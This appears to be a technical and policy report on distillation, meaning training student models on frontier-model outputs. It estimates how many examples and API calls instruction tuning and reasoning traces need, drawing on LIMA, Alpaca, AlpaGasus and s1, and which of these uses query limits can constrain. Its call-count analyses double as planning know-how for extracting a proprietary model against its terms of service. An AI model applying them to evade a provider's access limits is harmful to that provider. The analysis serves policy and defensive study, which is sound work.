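# How many frontier-model outputs each kind of training needs, and which uses query limits can constrain

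## What can a frontier model's outputs be used for in training, and how should they be counted?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The strongest teachers are frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Their developers mostly sell access through an interface and keep the weights (the numbers that make up the model) private, but anyone with an account can send such a model text, store its outputs and train on them. Terms of service have long forbidden using the outputs to train competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a very large scale.

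How many outputs a student needs depends first of all on where in its training they go.

### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next token better. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of an online course on the later stages of training that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the lecture, a pretrained Llama model is given a line about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues to the governor of Florida, while a model of the same size with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

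This further training, called post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where π is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

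The developer may next train the model on preferences. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and that choice is a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer runs the reward model on its own hardware and can score as many new answers as it likes.

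In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own answers to a batch of prompts, the answers are scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can provide the scores, but in mathematics and programming they often come from comparing the final answer with the known one or running tests. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how RL with such checks became central to post-training with DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a practitioner's essay, accordingly treats distilled text as mostly "cold-start data", which gets the student to the point where RL can make the larger gains.

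RL also limits what a teacher can contribute. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that another model's generations cannot replace those attempts. A frontier model can still write the problems and grade the student's answers.

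### Six uses, and when the calls fall

Existing lists of uses come mostly from people worried about misuse. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists generating synthetic data, extracting reasoning, cleaning data and scoring answers for RL. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, adds requests for the teacher model to critique someone else's reasoning or explain its grading method. To estimate how many outputs each use needs, it is more helpful to sort the uses by what a single output contains and when the trainer needs it.

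| Use | What one output contains | Stage it feeds | When the calls fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | One answer, often a few hundred tokens | SFT | Once, before training |
| Reasoning traces | Step-by-step working and a final answer, thousands of tokens | SFT | Once, before training |
| Agent trajectories | The full record of work on one task: actions, tool calls and their results, over many exchanges | SFT | Once, before training |
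| Preference labels | A verdict of a few tokens, longer if the grader gives reasons | Reward model, or direct training on the pairs | Once, or again in rounds as the student changes |
| Tasks and tests | A problem with an answer key, a test suite or a rubric | RL | Once, before training |
| Live grading | A score for one answer the student has just written | RL | Throughout the run |

Here, an exchange means one request and its response. The table has no row for data cleaning because it produces no training examples. The calls that cleaning requires appear below as part of the other uses.

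The last column matters most for any limit on access. Someone who needs a fixed set of texts can gather it slowly, from several accounts, months ahead, and reuse it for the next model. Live grading does not allow this, because the answers to be scored do not exist until the student model writes them, and the training run must either wait for the scores or continue without them.

The number of frontier-model calls a task needs depends on how its answers are graded. If a program can check the answers, the developer can get the task from the frontier model once and reuse it for any number of attempts without another call. For open-ended work, the frontier model may instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives the instructions for one rubric generator, which call for 7 to 20 weighted items per question. It also gives a rubric for a museum exhibit,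 which begins by requiring exactly five distinct artifacts. A model then has to check every answer against every item. If the frontier model does this, the developer needs it for live grading as well as for writing the rubrics. The developer can avoid those extra calls by running a cheaper model on its own hardware, provided that model grades well enough.

### Text instead of probabilities

"Distillation" used to mean something narrower, and the older results can mislead about how much data is enough. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all the probabilities that a large one gave, including those for wrong answers. In their illustration, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of passing for a carrot. Ratios like this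 carry information about how the teacher generalises. To make the small probabilities count in training, the method divides the network's raw scores z by a temperature T before converting them:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher T gives a flatter distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

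A language model produces such a distribution over its whole vocabulary at every token, but a buyer of its text sees only the one token sampled at each position. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* shows that the target then becomes 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, which reduces the distillation formula to ordinary SFT. Some interfaces have returned partial probabilities, but users on OpenAI's developer forum report, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, that the company has offered none for its reasoning models since o1-preview in 2024. Even with full probabilities, token-by-token matching normally requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, as Lambert notes.

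Hinton and colleagues found that a student with access to the teacher's probabilities can often learn from much less data. Numbers from that literature are therefore a poor guide to how much text an outsider needs, as are numbers from much of what laboratories now do internally. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many laboratories train a specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists in one student. The student writes its own answers, and the specialists act as teachers and grade every token, which requires their probabilities.

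Text has two further drawbacks as a teaching signal. It mixes what the teacher decided with how the teacher phrases things, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style (2026)* argues that learning the phrasing as well hurts a small student. The most useful text may also be missing, because developers of reasoning models usually hide the full trace and show a summary. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI compared the two on coding and defensive security work, and that students trained on exact traces beat those trained on summaries. So "a thousand traces" can mean a thousand originals or a thousand reconstructions, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

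### Examples, calls, tokens and money

Most papers report the number of training examples, which doesn't account for their length. Lambert's figures for three well-known datasets show how much length varies. Stanford Alpaca, an early set of instructions and answers, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per example. Tülu 3 has about 500 tokens per example. OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning traces, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or some 8,300 per example. A thousand OpenThoughts 3 examples therefore contain about as much text as 43,000 Alpaca examples.

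The number also leaves out everything the developer threw away. A common procedure, rejection sampling, has a model write several answers to each prompt and keeps only the best. Other filters remove problems that are too easy, or duplicates, or broken formatting. It therefore helps to separate the kept examples, which end up in the training set, from the total calls, which include every request made to obtain, filter and grade them:

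total calls = kept examples ÷ acceptance rate + filtering and grading calls

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The acceptance rate is the share of generated examples that are kept. Grading calls are very different from generating calls, so the second formula has to be applied to each kind separately and the results added.

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 reasoning traces and keeps one in ten of those it generates. That takes 10,000 calls, or 20,000 if the same frontier model also grades each candidate once. Say each problem is 500 tokens long, each trace 8,000 and each verdict 50, and take made-up prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Generation then costs $810 and grading costs $175, nearly all of it for input tokens. The total is $985, whereas multiplying 1,000 examples by the price of a single trace gives only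 $81. If the developer can check the answers with a program instead of the model, only the 10,000 generating calls remain, which is still ten times the number of traces kept.

The call count for trajectories also depends on the number of exchanges in each. If an agent takes 50 exchanges per task and half the attempts succeed, collecting 1,000 successful trajectories requires 100,000 calls. Trajectories also use a lot of input, because each new request normally includes the whole record so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 1.2 million input tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated input, which reduces the added cost.

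The idea of a kept example does not apply to live grading, so only the second term of the first formula remains. That term grows with the number of answers the student writes. Even an RL stage with 10,000 prompts produces 320,000 answers to score if the student answers each prompt 16 times and goes through the set twice.

The choice of unit also determines which limits matter, since a provider may cap requests or tokens per minute (a rate limit) or one customer's total use (a query budget).

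### What "enough" refers to

A claim that 1,000 examples are enough is meaningful only if the goal is specified. The least demanding goal is to change the format of a model's answers so that it responds like an assistant. Reaching a given score on one benchmark is more demanding, but only for the skills that benchmark tests. Whether a student model matches its teacher also depends on the test. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) brought a student with 14 billion parameters to a level comparable with its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of chat prompts judged by another model. This result doesn't establish how the two would compare on a long programming task. Requiring identical outputs would be too strict, as *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) points out, because a model that samples its words can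 answer the same prompt differently each time.

A student model that does well across many kinds of task takes the most resources to train. Frontier-model answers can supply its first SFT set. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects that it will then need a long process of generating and filtering more data, along with extensive RL, to come near the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

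Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give this dependence on a target a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program includes whatever adapts the model, whether training examples, a small set of extra weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers build short programs and treat their lengths as upper bounds. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks they tried (school mathematics, translation and following instructions). When a model had only been pretrained, reaching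 the best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. The researchers don't set one length and score that define an easy adaptation, because they see no principled way to choose.

This partly supports the small numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the work of finding it, and finding a few kilobytes of well-chosen examples may take a very large number of calls.

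Their measure also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. Elicitation brings out an ability that the student already largely has from pretraining, so most of the information needed for the task is already in θ, and a short program can supply the rest. Teaching supplies information that θ lacks. Lambert mostly favors the elicitation view, in which the pretrained model sets the ceiling and post-training brings the model closer to it, but leaves open whether large-scale RL also creates new abilities. Critics of this view have pointed out that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more fine-tuning. This is some evidence against a strong version of the view, though it would also happen if some abilities were harder to bring out than others.

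A result achieved with few examples depends on the student model as much as on the dataset. The same thousand traces may help a model a lot if it has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, but very little otherwise. Some of that earlier training data may itself have come from a frontier model. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, developers also put distilled text into the later part of pretraining, and a paper that starts from a finished base model does not count those outputs.

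## How many examples does it take to teach instruction following?

Instruction tuning is SFT on requests paired with good responses. The best-known low figure for it is 1,000 examples, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which researchers still cite as evidence that post-training needs very little data. Developers of current open models use hundreds of times as many, but the extra examples mostly serve goals that *LIMA* didn't test.

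### A thousand examples, written by people

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts with one response each, about 750,000 tokens in total. They used no preference labels or RL.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
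| wikiHow, how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, short fiction and poems | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

LIMA's training responses came from people and forums, not from a stronger model, so training on them was not distillation. LIMA shows that turning a text predictor into an assistant can take little data, whoever supplies it.

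Choosing the data took a lot of work, and website users had already done some of it by voting. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer communities, the researchers took high-scoring questions and their top answers. They kept an answer only if it had at least 10 points, was 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and avoided the first person and references to other answers. They also wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, and picked the final version of the model by hand using 50 further prompts.

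Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of four other models as of April 2023. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so the raters preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's 57% of the time. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses, and judged half excellent and 88% good enough to meet the request.

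To see which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on several other sets and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points. The filtered set also did better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer a "how to" question. The researchers take this as a sign that diversity helps, though the two sources differ in other ways. The grade stayed flat as the Stack Exchange set grew up to 16-fold.

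Adding a few examples of a missing format had a much larger effect. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contain no conversations, and in 10 test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers retrained it with 30 added dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment (here, training a model to act as an assistant) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning which of the many kinds of text it can already produce are right for an assistant. They reason that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

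Even if a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, teaching it to use that knowledge well could still take many examples.

### Early sets from proprietary models

Two other well-known sets from the spring of 2023 did use a proprietary model's outputs. To build *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003 as examples, asked for more, and got 52,000 distinct instructions and responses for less than $500, about one cent each. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost less than $100.

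Alpaca needed far fewer requests than examples because its pipeline generated 20 instructions at once, according to Stanford's notes on the code. If every instruction had been usable, 2,600 requests would have produced the whole set. A cap on requests would therefore have constrained Alpaca much less than a cap on tokens.

Five of the student authors compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that the test was small. They also found that Alpaca hallucinated more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974.

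A team from several universities built LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) by training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The training cost about $300. No limit on the team's own access to ChatGPT could have prevented this, because all the training data came from queries other people had already made.

LMSYS had GPT-4 score the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics.

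### Style comes quickly, accuracy doesn't

Results like these led many people to think that cheap copies would soon catch up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on amounts of imitation data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They too built their main dataset without calling the interface, using about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a public research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

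About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but these ratings stopped improving early as the amount of imitation data grew. More imitation data brought little or no improvement on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions that Wikipedia can answer), and on some of these tests the students scored below the untuned models they started from.

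The students did learn ChatGPT's use of lists and its authoritative tone, both of which a rater who doesn't check the facts will reward. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. That rose to 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% agreement between two samples from ChatGPT. The authoritative tone took even less data, rising from 57% of answers to 99% with the first 20 million tokens.

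The Natural Questions results show that the data mix was a large part of the problem. The untuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad dataset lowered the student's score to 15. Gudibande and colleagues then had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on those raised the score to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap between the untuned model and ChatGPT. A few thousand outputs can thus greatly improve performance on one narrow task, even when a much larger general set does not help.

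Gudibande and colleagues argue that more data failed to close the gap in general ability because the students lacked ChatGPT's knowledge. The imitation set was about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, and they thought it unreasonable to expect it to supply the missing knowledge. Moving to a larger pretrained model helped far more than adding imitation data. A student that learns to reproduce confident answers to questions it can't answer may also be learning to guess.

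This supports the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis about where knowledge comes from. It is less useful as evidence about distillation today because the students were small and weak by current standards, the data was casual chat, and the only method was SFT. The researchers noted that using the teacher to provide feedback for RL might work better.

The corollary about small datasets has held up less well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

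P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, for example, a developer would need 16 times as many examples to double the accuracy. This relationship can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the researchers tested only up to about 10,000 examples. Within that range, they saw no early plateau like the one Zhou and colleagues had found for helpfulness grades.

They also sorted the students' wrong answers on math and fact-combining questions by type of error. After 100 examples, the students had mostly stopped making formatting mistakes, but their reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and beyond.

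In another experiment they compared two ways of spending 1,000 examples on Llama 3 8B. After training on LIMA's set, the model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After training on 1,000 GSM8K problems, it solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the more accurate one in 0.24%. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that combine facts. But a win rate from a model judge is poor evidence of accuracy, and most claims that a small instruction set is enough depend on such win rates.

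Raghavendra and colleagues also suspect that post-training can add knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions and answers about 100 news events that happened after its training data ends. Accuracy on direct questions rose from 8% to 65%, but this may be little more than memorization, because the training set contained those questions. Accuracy reached 37% on questions that required combining the new fact with another, and 55% for a model that had first practiced this kind of reasoning on older facts.

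Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose measure of task complexity appeared above, respond that the hypothesis can't be tested without a target score, as their results on GSM8K show. None of their pretrained models scored above 29.6% without adaptation, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer ones added almost nothing. So most of the improvement can take very little information, while the last part may take far more than a small dataset contains.

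### How many calls a filtered set takes

LIMA used examples chosen by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, automated the selection by asking ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every example in the Alpaca set from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA models trained on this subset beat those trained on the full set on four collections of test prompts. In a smaller comparison judged by people, the 13-billion-parameter version won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33. About 6,000 of the selected examples were enough to match the full set.

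Filtering reduced the number of examples the student needed but took many more requests. Rating one example per request took 52,002 requests, or 5.6 for each example kept, in addition to those that had produced the set. Since Alpaca's pipeline generated 20 instructions at a time, the filtering may have used around 20 times as many requests as the generation.

On MMLU, though, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set scored 38.8%, against 40.9% for the one trained on the full set. Coding results were also weak, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the filter keeping only 85 of 718 coding examples, a smaller share than it kept overall.

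Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, filtered a larger pool with fewer calls. They wanted the best few thousand examples from a pool of 300,000, too many for them to have ChatGPT grade each one. They took 2,000 examples from Alpaca and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time, and then rank the six versions together. They did the same with the responses, asking for better quality instead. Each example therefore took ten rewrites and two rankings, for a total of about 24,000 calls. They then trained two small models to predict the scores and ran them on the whole pool on their own hardware. The same method would work for a pool of any size with no further calls to ChatGPT.

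Their students, called Deita, did well on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. With LLaMA 13B as the student, training on 6,000 selected examples gave a score of 6.46, compared with 5.84 for 6,000 random ones and 4.29 for LIMA's 1,000. This suggests that LIMA's set works less well on a smaller student and on a test with multi-turn conversations, mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues also found that 3,000 selected examples worked as well as the whole pool, and that adding more eventually lowered the score.

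But the pool of 300,000 candidates came from several public datasets, full of text that ChatGPT had already written for other people. A developer who had to generate all the candidates would need far more calls than the 24,000 used for grading. They would need fewer if they could ask for good examples directly, but it isn't clear how much of the filtering that would replace.

Grading may not even be necessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, which requires no model calls. GPT-4 and another model judge preferred students trained on these examples to both LIMA and AlpaGasus, although a bias toward thorough-looking answers could explain part of the result.

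More recent work with newer student models also suggests that much of an old instruction set can be dropped. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the examples did better on nearly every evaluation than models trained on the full set. The gains were large for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral when trained on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4.

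However, the best share to keep varies widely. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that training on the top 1% of another set, WizardLM, beat training on all of it, and that 15 to 25% worked best. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best share at 50% for Orca-GPT4 and 80% for Evol-Instruct, and attributes these high shares to the sets' higher quality and complexity. For reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) comes close to the full set's results with 30% of the data.

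These percentages reflect the quality of the datasets more than how many examples instruction following takes. A small part of a dataset is enough when many of its examples are bad or repetitive, whereas most of a well-filtered dataset is worth using. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) adds that many such studies never report how the model performs without fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell what even the small set contributed. It also finds that the advantage of the best selection methods shrinks as more examples are selected.

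### What hundreds of thousands of examples add

Open recipes have meanwhile moved to larger instruction datasets. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 used 326,000 examples in 2023, and its successor, Tülu 3, uses about 940,000. The institute's Olmo 3 models also train on at least hundreds of thousands.

Hundreds of thousands of examples look excessive for teaching pleasant and helpful chat, at least on tests that use a model as judge. Liu and colleagues compared their 6,000 examples with Tülu 2's 326,000 on the same pretrained model, LLaMA 2 13B. The smaller set scored 6.65 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.70 for the larger set, and did slightly better on AlpacaEval.

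The developers of Tülu and Olmo want one model to do more than that, though. Besides ordinary conversations, the Tülu 3 set includes large blocks of mathematics, programming, multilingual text, scientific tasks and requests that the model should refuse. Each of these has its own learning curve. LIMA's examples did little for school mathematics, the broad ChatGPT data made factual answers worse, and AlpaGasus lost some coding ability after losing coding examples. In all three cases, examples of other things did not substitute for examples of the skill itself.

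The number of skills a developer wants to teach helps explain the large totals. Gudibande and colleagues used about 6,000 examples for one kind of factual question. At that rate, 50 skills would need 300,000 examples, even if every example were useful. Aiming for a higher score on each skill raises the number further, because under the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found, each additional point takes more examples than the last. The same study found that larger models gained more from additional data than smaller ones, so a developer who uses a small dataset gives up more potential improvement in a larger model.

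Leaving examples out is also risky when the developer doesn't know what users will ask. Selection works best with a definite target, and it can remove a rare skill without anyone noticing until a test covers it. LIMA had a related weakness. Zhou and colleagues warned that it was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a poor answer. Examples cost around a cent each in 2023, and the developer had already paid for pretraining, so there was little reason to accept those risks for a smaller set.

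Some open recipes may not need their full set. But the studies that cut instruction data down mostly used sets from 2023, such as Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, and a subset that gives better results on a handful of tests might still give worse results on the dozens that a general model has to pass. Later training stages also complicate the comparison. Tülu 3 continues with preference data and RL, which could make up for some gaps in the instruction set or could depend on skills that only the larger set had taught. In 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects revived the claim that about a thousand examples are enough, this time for reasoning traces and with much stronger student models.

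## Can a thousand reasoning traces make a reasoning model?

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, often checking steps and switching approaches. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In early 2025, the academic projects s1 and LIMO each trained the same ordinary open-weight model to outperform o1-preview on competition mathematics. Both used SFT alone, s1 with 1,000 reasoning traces and LIMO with about 800.

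The finding has mostly held up for mathematics, at least with a student model as strong as the one these projects started from. But the developers chose s1's 1,000 examples from about 59,000 questions, after sending every question to a proprietary model.

### From 59,029 questions to 1,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues released s1 in January 2025. They wanted the simplest way to give a model strong reasoning and let it do better by thinking for longer. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them from NuminaMath, a large public collection of mathematics problems. They also compiled two small sets of their own, from Stanford's statistics PhD qualifying exams and from brain-teasers used in job interviews at trading firms.

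They sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose interface returned the full reasoning trace at the time, and stored each trace with its answer. They removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with their test questions, then applied three filters.

The quality filter first removed questions on which the interface had returned an error, leaving 54,116. It then removed those with formatting problems, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. The researchers took 384 of their final examples directly from this pool because they trusted the source datasets.

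To filter out easy questions, the researchers had two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempt each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the attempts with the reference answer. The researchers removed any question that either model solved, which left 24,496 questions.

To make the examples diverse, the researchers used Claude to sort the questions into subject areas from a standard classification of mathematics. They then picked an area at random, drew a question from it, favoring those with long traces, and repeated this until they had 1,000 examples from 50 areas.

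Most of this selection did not depend on whether Gemini had answered correctly, and only a little over half of the final 1,000 answers were right. Training on the set still worked, which suggests that the student was learning how to work through problems more than any particular mathematics.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the two models from the difficulty filter. Training on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, guessed that this cost about $6, and people have quoted similarly low figures for s1 ever since. Six dollars would mean a low price of less than $1 per processor-hour, but the larger problem is that the guess covers only the final training run and leaves out the cost of the traces, the grading and every other experiment.

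Muennighoff and colleagues also control how long the model reasons when it is in use, a technique they call budget forcing. If the model has been reasoning for too long, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software removes that marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model often rechecks its work. The extra reasoning uses more of the student's computing power but needs no outputs from the teacher.

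With budget forcing, s1 outscored o1-preview in mathematics but was well behind it in science. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, s1 scored 56.7% and o1-preview 44.6%. On MATH500, a set of 500 somewhat easier competition problems, s1 scored 93.0% and o1-preview 85.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, s1 scored 59.6% and o1-preview 73.3%.

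### Counting the calls

Muennighoff and colleagues report how many questions remained after each step but not how many requests they made. If each trace, each graded attempt and each classification took one request, they made roughly 187,000 in total.

| Step | Examples left | Requests to Gemini or Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Collect questions | 59,029 | 0 |
| Generate traces with Gemini, drop errors | 54,116 | 59,029 |
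| Drop formatting problems | 51,581 | 0 |
| Grade two attempts per question with Claude | 24,496 | about 103,000 |
| Classify by subject with Claude, then sample | 1,000 | about 24,500 |

That is 187 requests for each example kept, 59 of them to the teacher. The two Qwen models also made about 103,000 attempts, but anyone can run those models on their own hardware. The true total was probably somewhat higher, because some of the 384 trusted examples were chosen partly on whether Gemini's answer was correct, which someone or something had to check.

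Most of these requests didn't need a frontier model, because a program or a small local model could have graded most of the attempts and sorted the questions by subject. The 59,029 traces are harder for a developer to replace.

Even that number reflects the researchers' decision to collect traces before choosing among the questions, which they did partly because they used trace length as a sign of difficulty. A developer with few queries could run the difficulty filter first and request traces only for the remaining questions, which on s1's numbers would cut requests to the teacher by about half. Choosing the final 1,000 questions without any traces would cut requests to 1,000, though nobody knows how much worse the resulting set would be.

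Later developers don't have to repeat this selection, because the 1,000 questions are public. Muennighoff and colleagues soon produced a second version, s1.1, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes as replacing the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They kept the questions, so this took about 1,000 new traces. The score on the 2024 AIME stayed at 56.7%, but correct answers on the first 15 questions of the 2025 contest rose from 4 to 9. So a team that reuses the published questions can get a better model than the original with about one-sixtieth of the requests to the teacher.

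### What the selection gained

To see whether the filters mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other sets drawn from their pool. The scores below are percentages and don't include the gain from adding "Wait".

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
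| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| s1's 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| The full pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on all 59,000 traces gave about the same accuracy as training on the selected 1,000, but took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. Filtering therefore saved computing power and produced a small dataset that others could reuse. It did not reduce the original team's use of Gemini, because the team filtered the traces after Gemini had generated them.

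The row for random selection better shows what someone with a tight query budget could achieve. Collecting 1,000 random traces would have taken only 1,000 requests, plus a few to replace errors, and training on them produced almost three-quarters of the gain on MATH500 but less than half on the harder AIME questions. Careful selection seems to matter most for the hardest problems, although the differences there are only a handful of questions. On the AIME, the researchers' 95% interval for the random set runs from 3.3 to 26.7 points behind s1's set. For the full pool, it runs from 13.3 points behind to 20 points ahead, so the experiment can't rule out that the other 58,000 traces helped a good deal.

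### LIMO

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes its name and argument from LIMA, the 1,000-example instruction-tuning set, and applies the argument to reasoning. Reported numbers vary because the paper has two versions. The first, from February 2025, used 817 examples, and its model scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME and 94.8% on MATH500. The second, from July 2025, used 800 examples selected by a different procedure, and its model scored 63.3% and 95.6%. The student in both was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The details below come from the second version.

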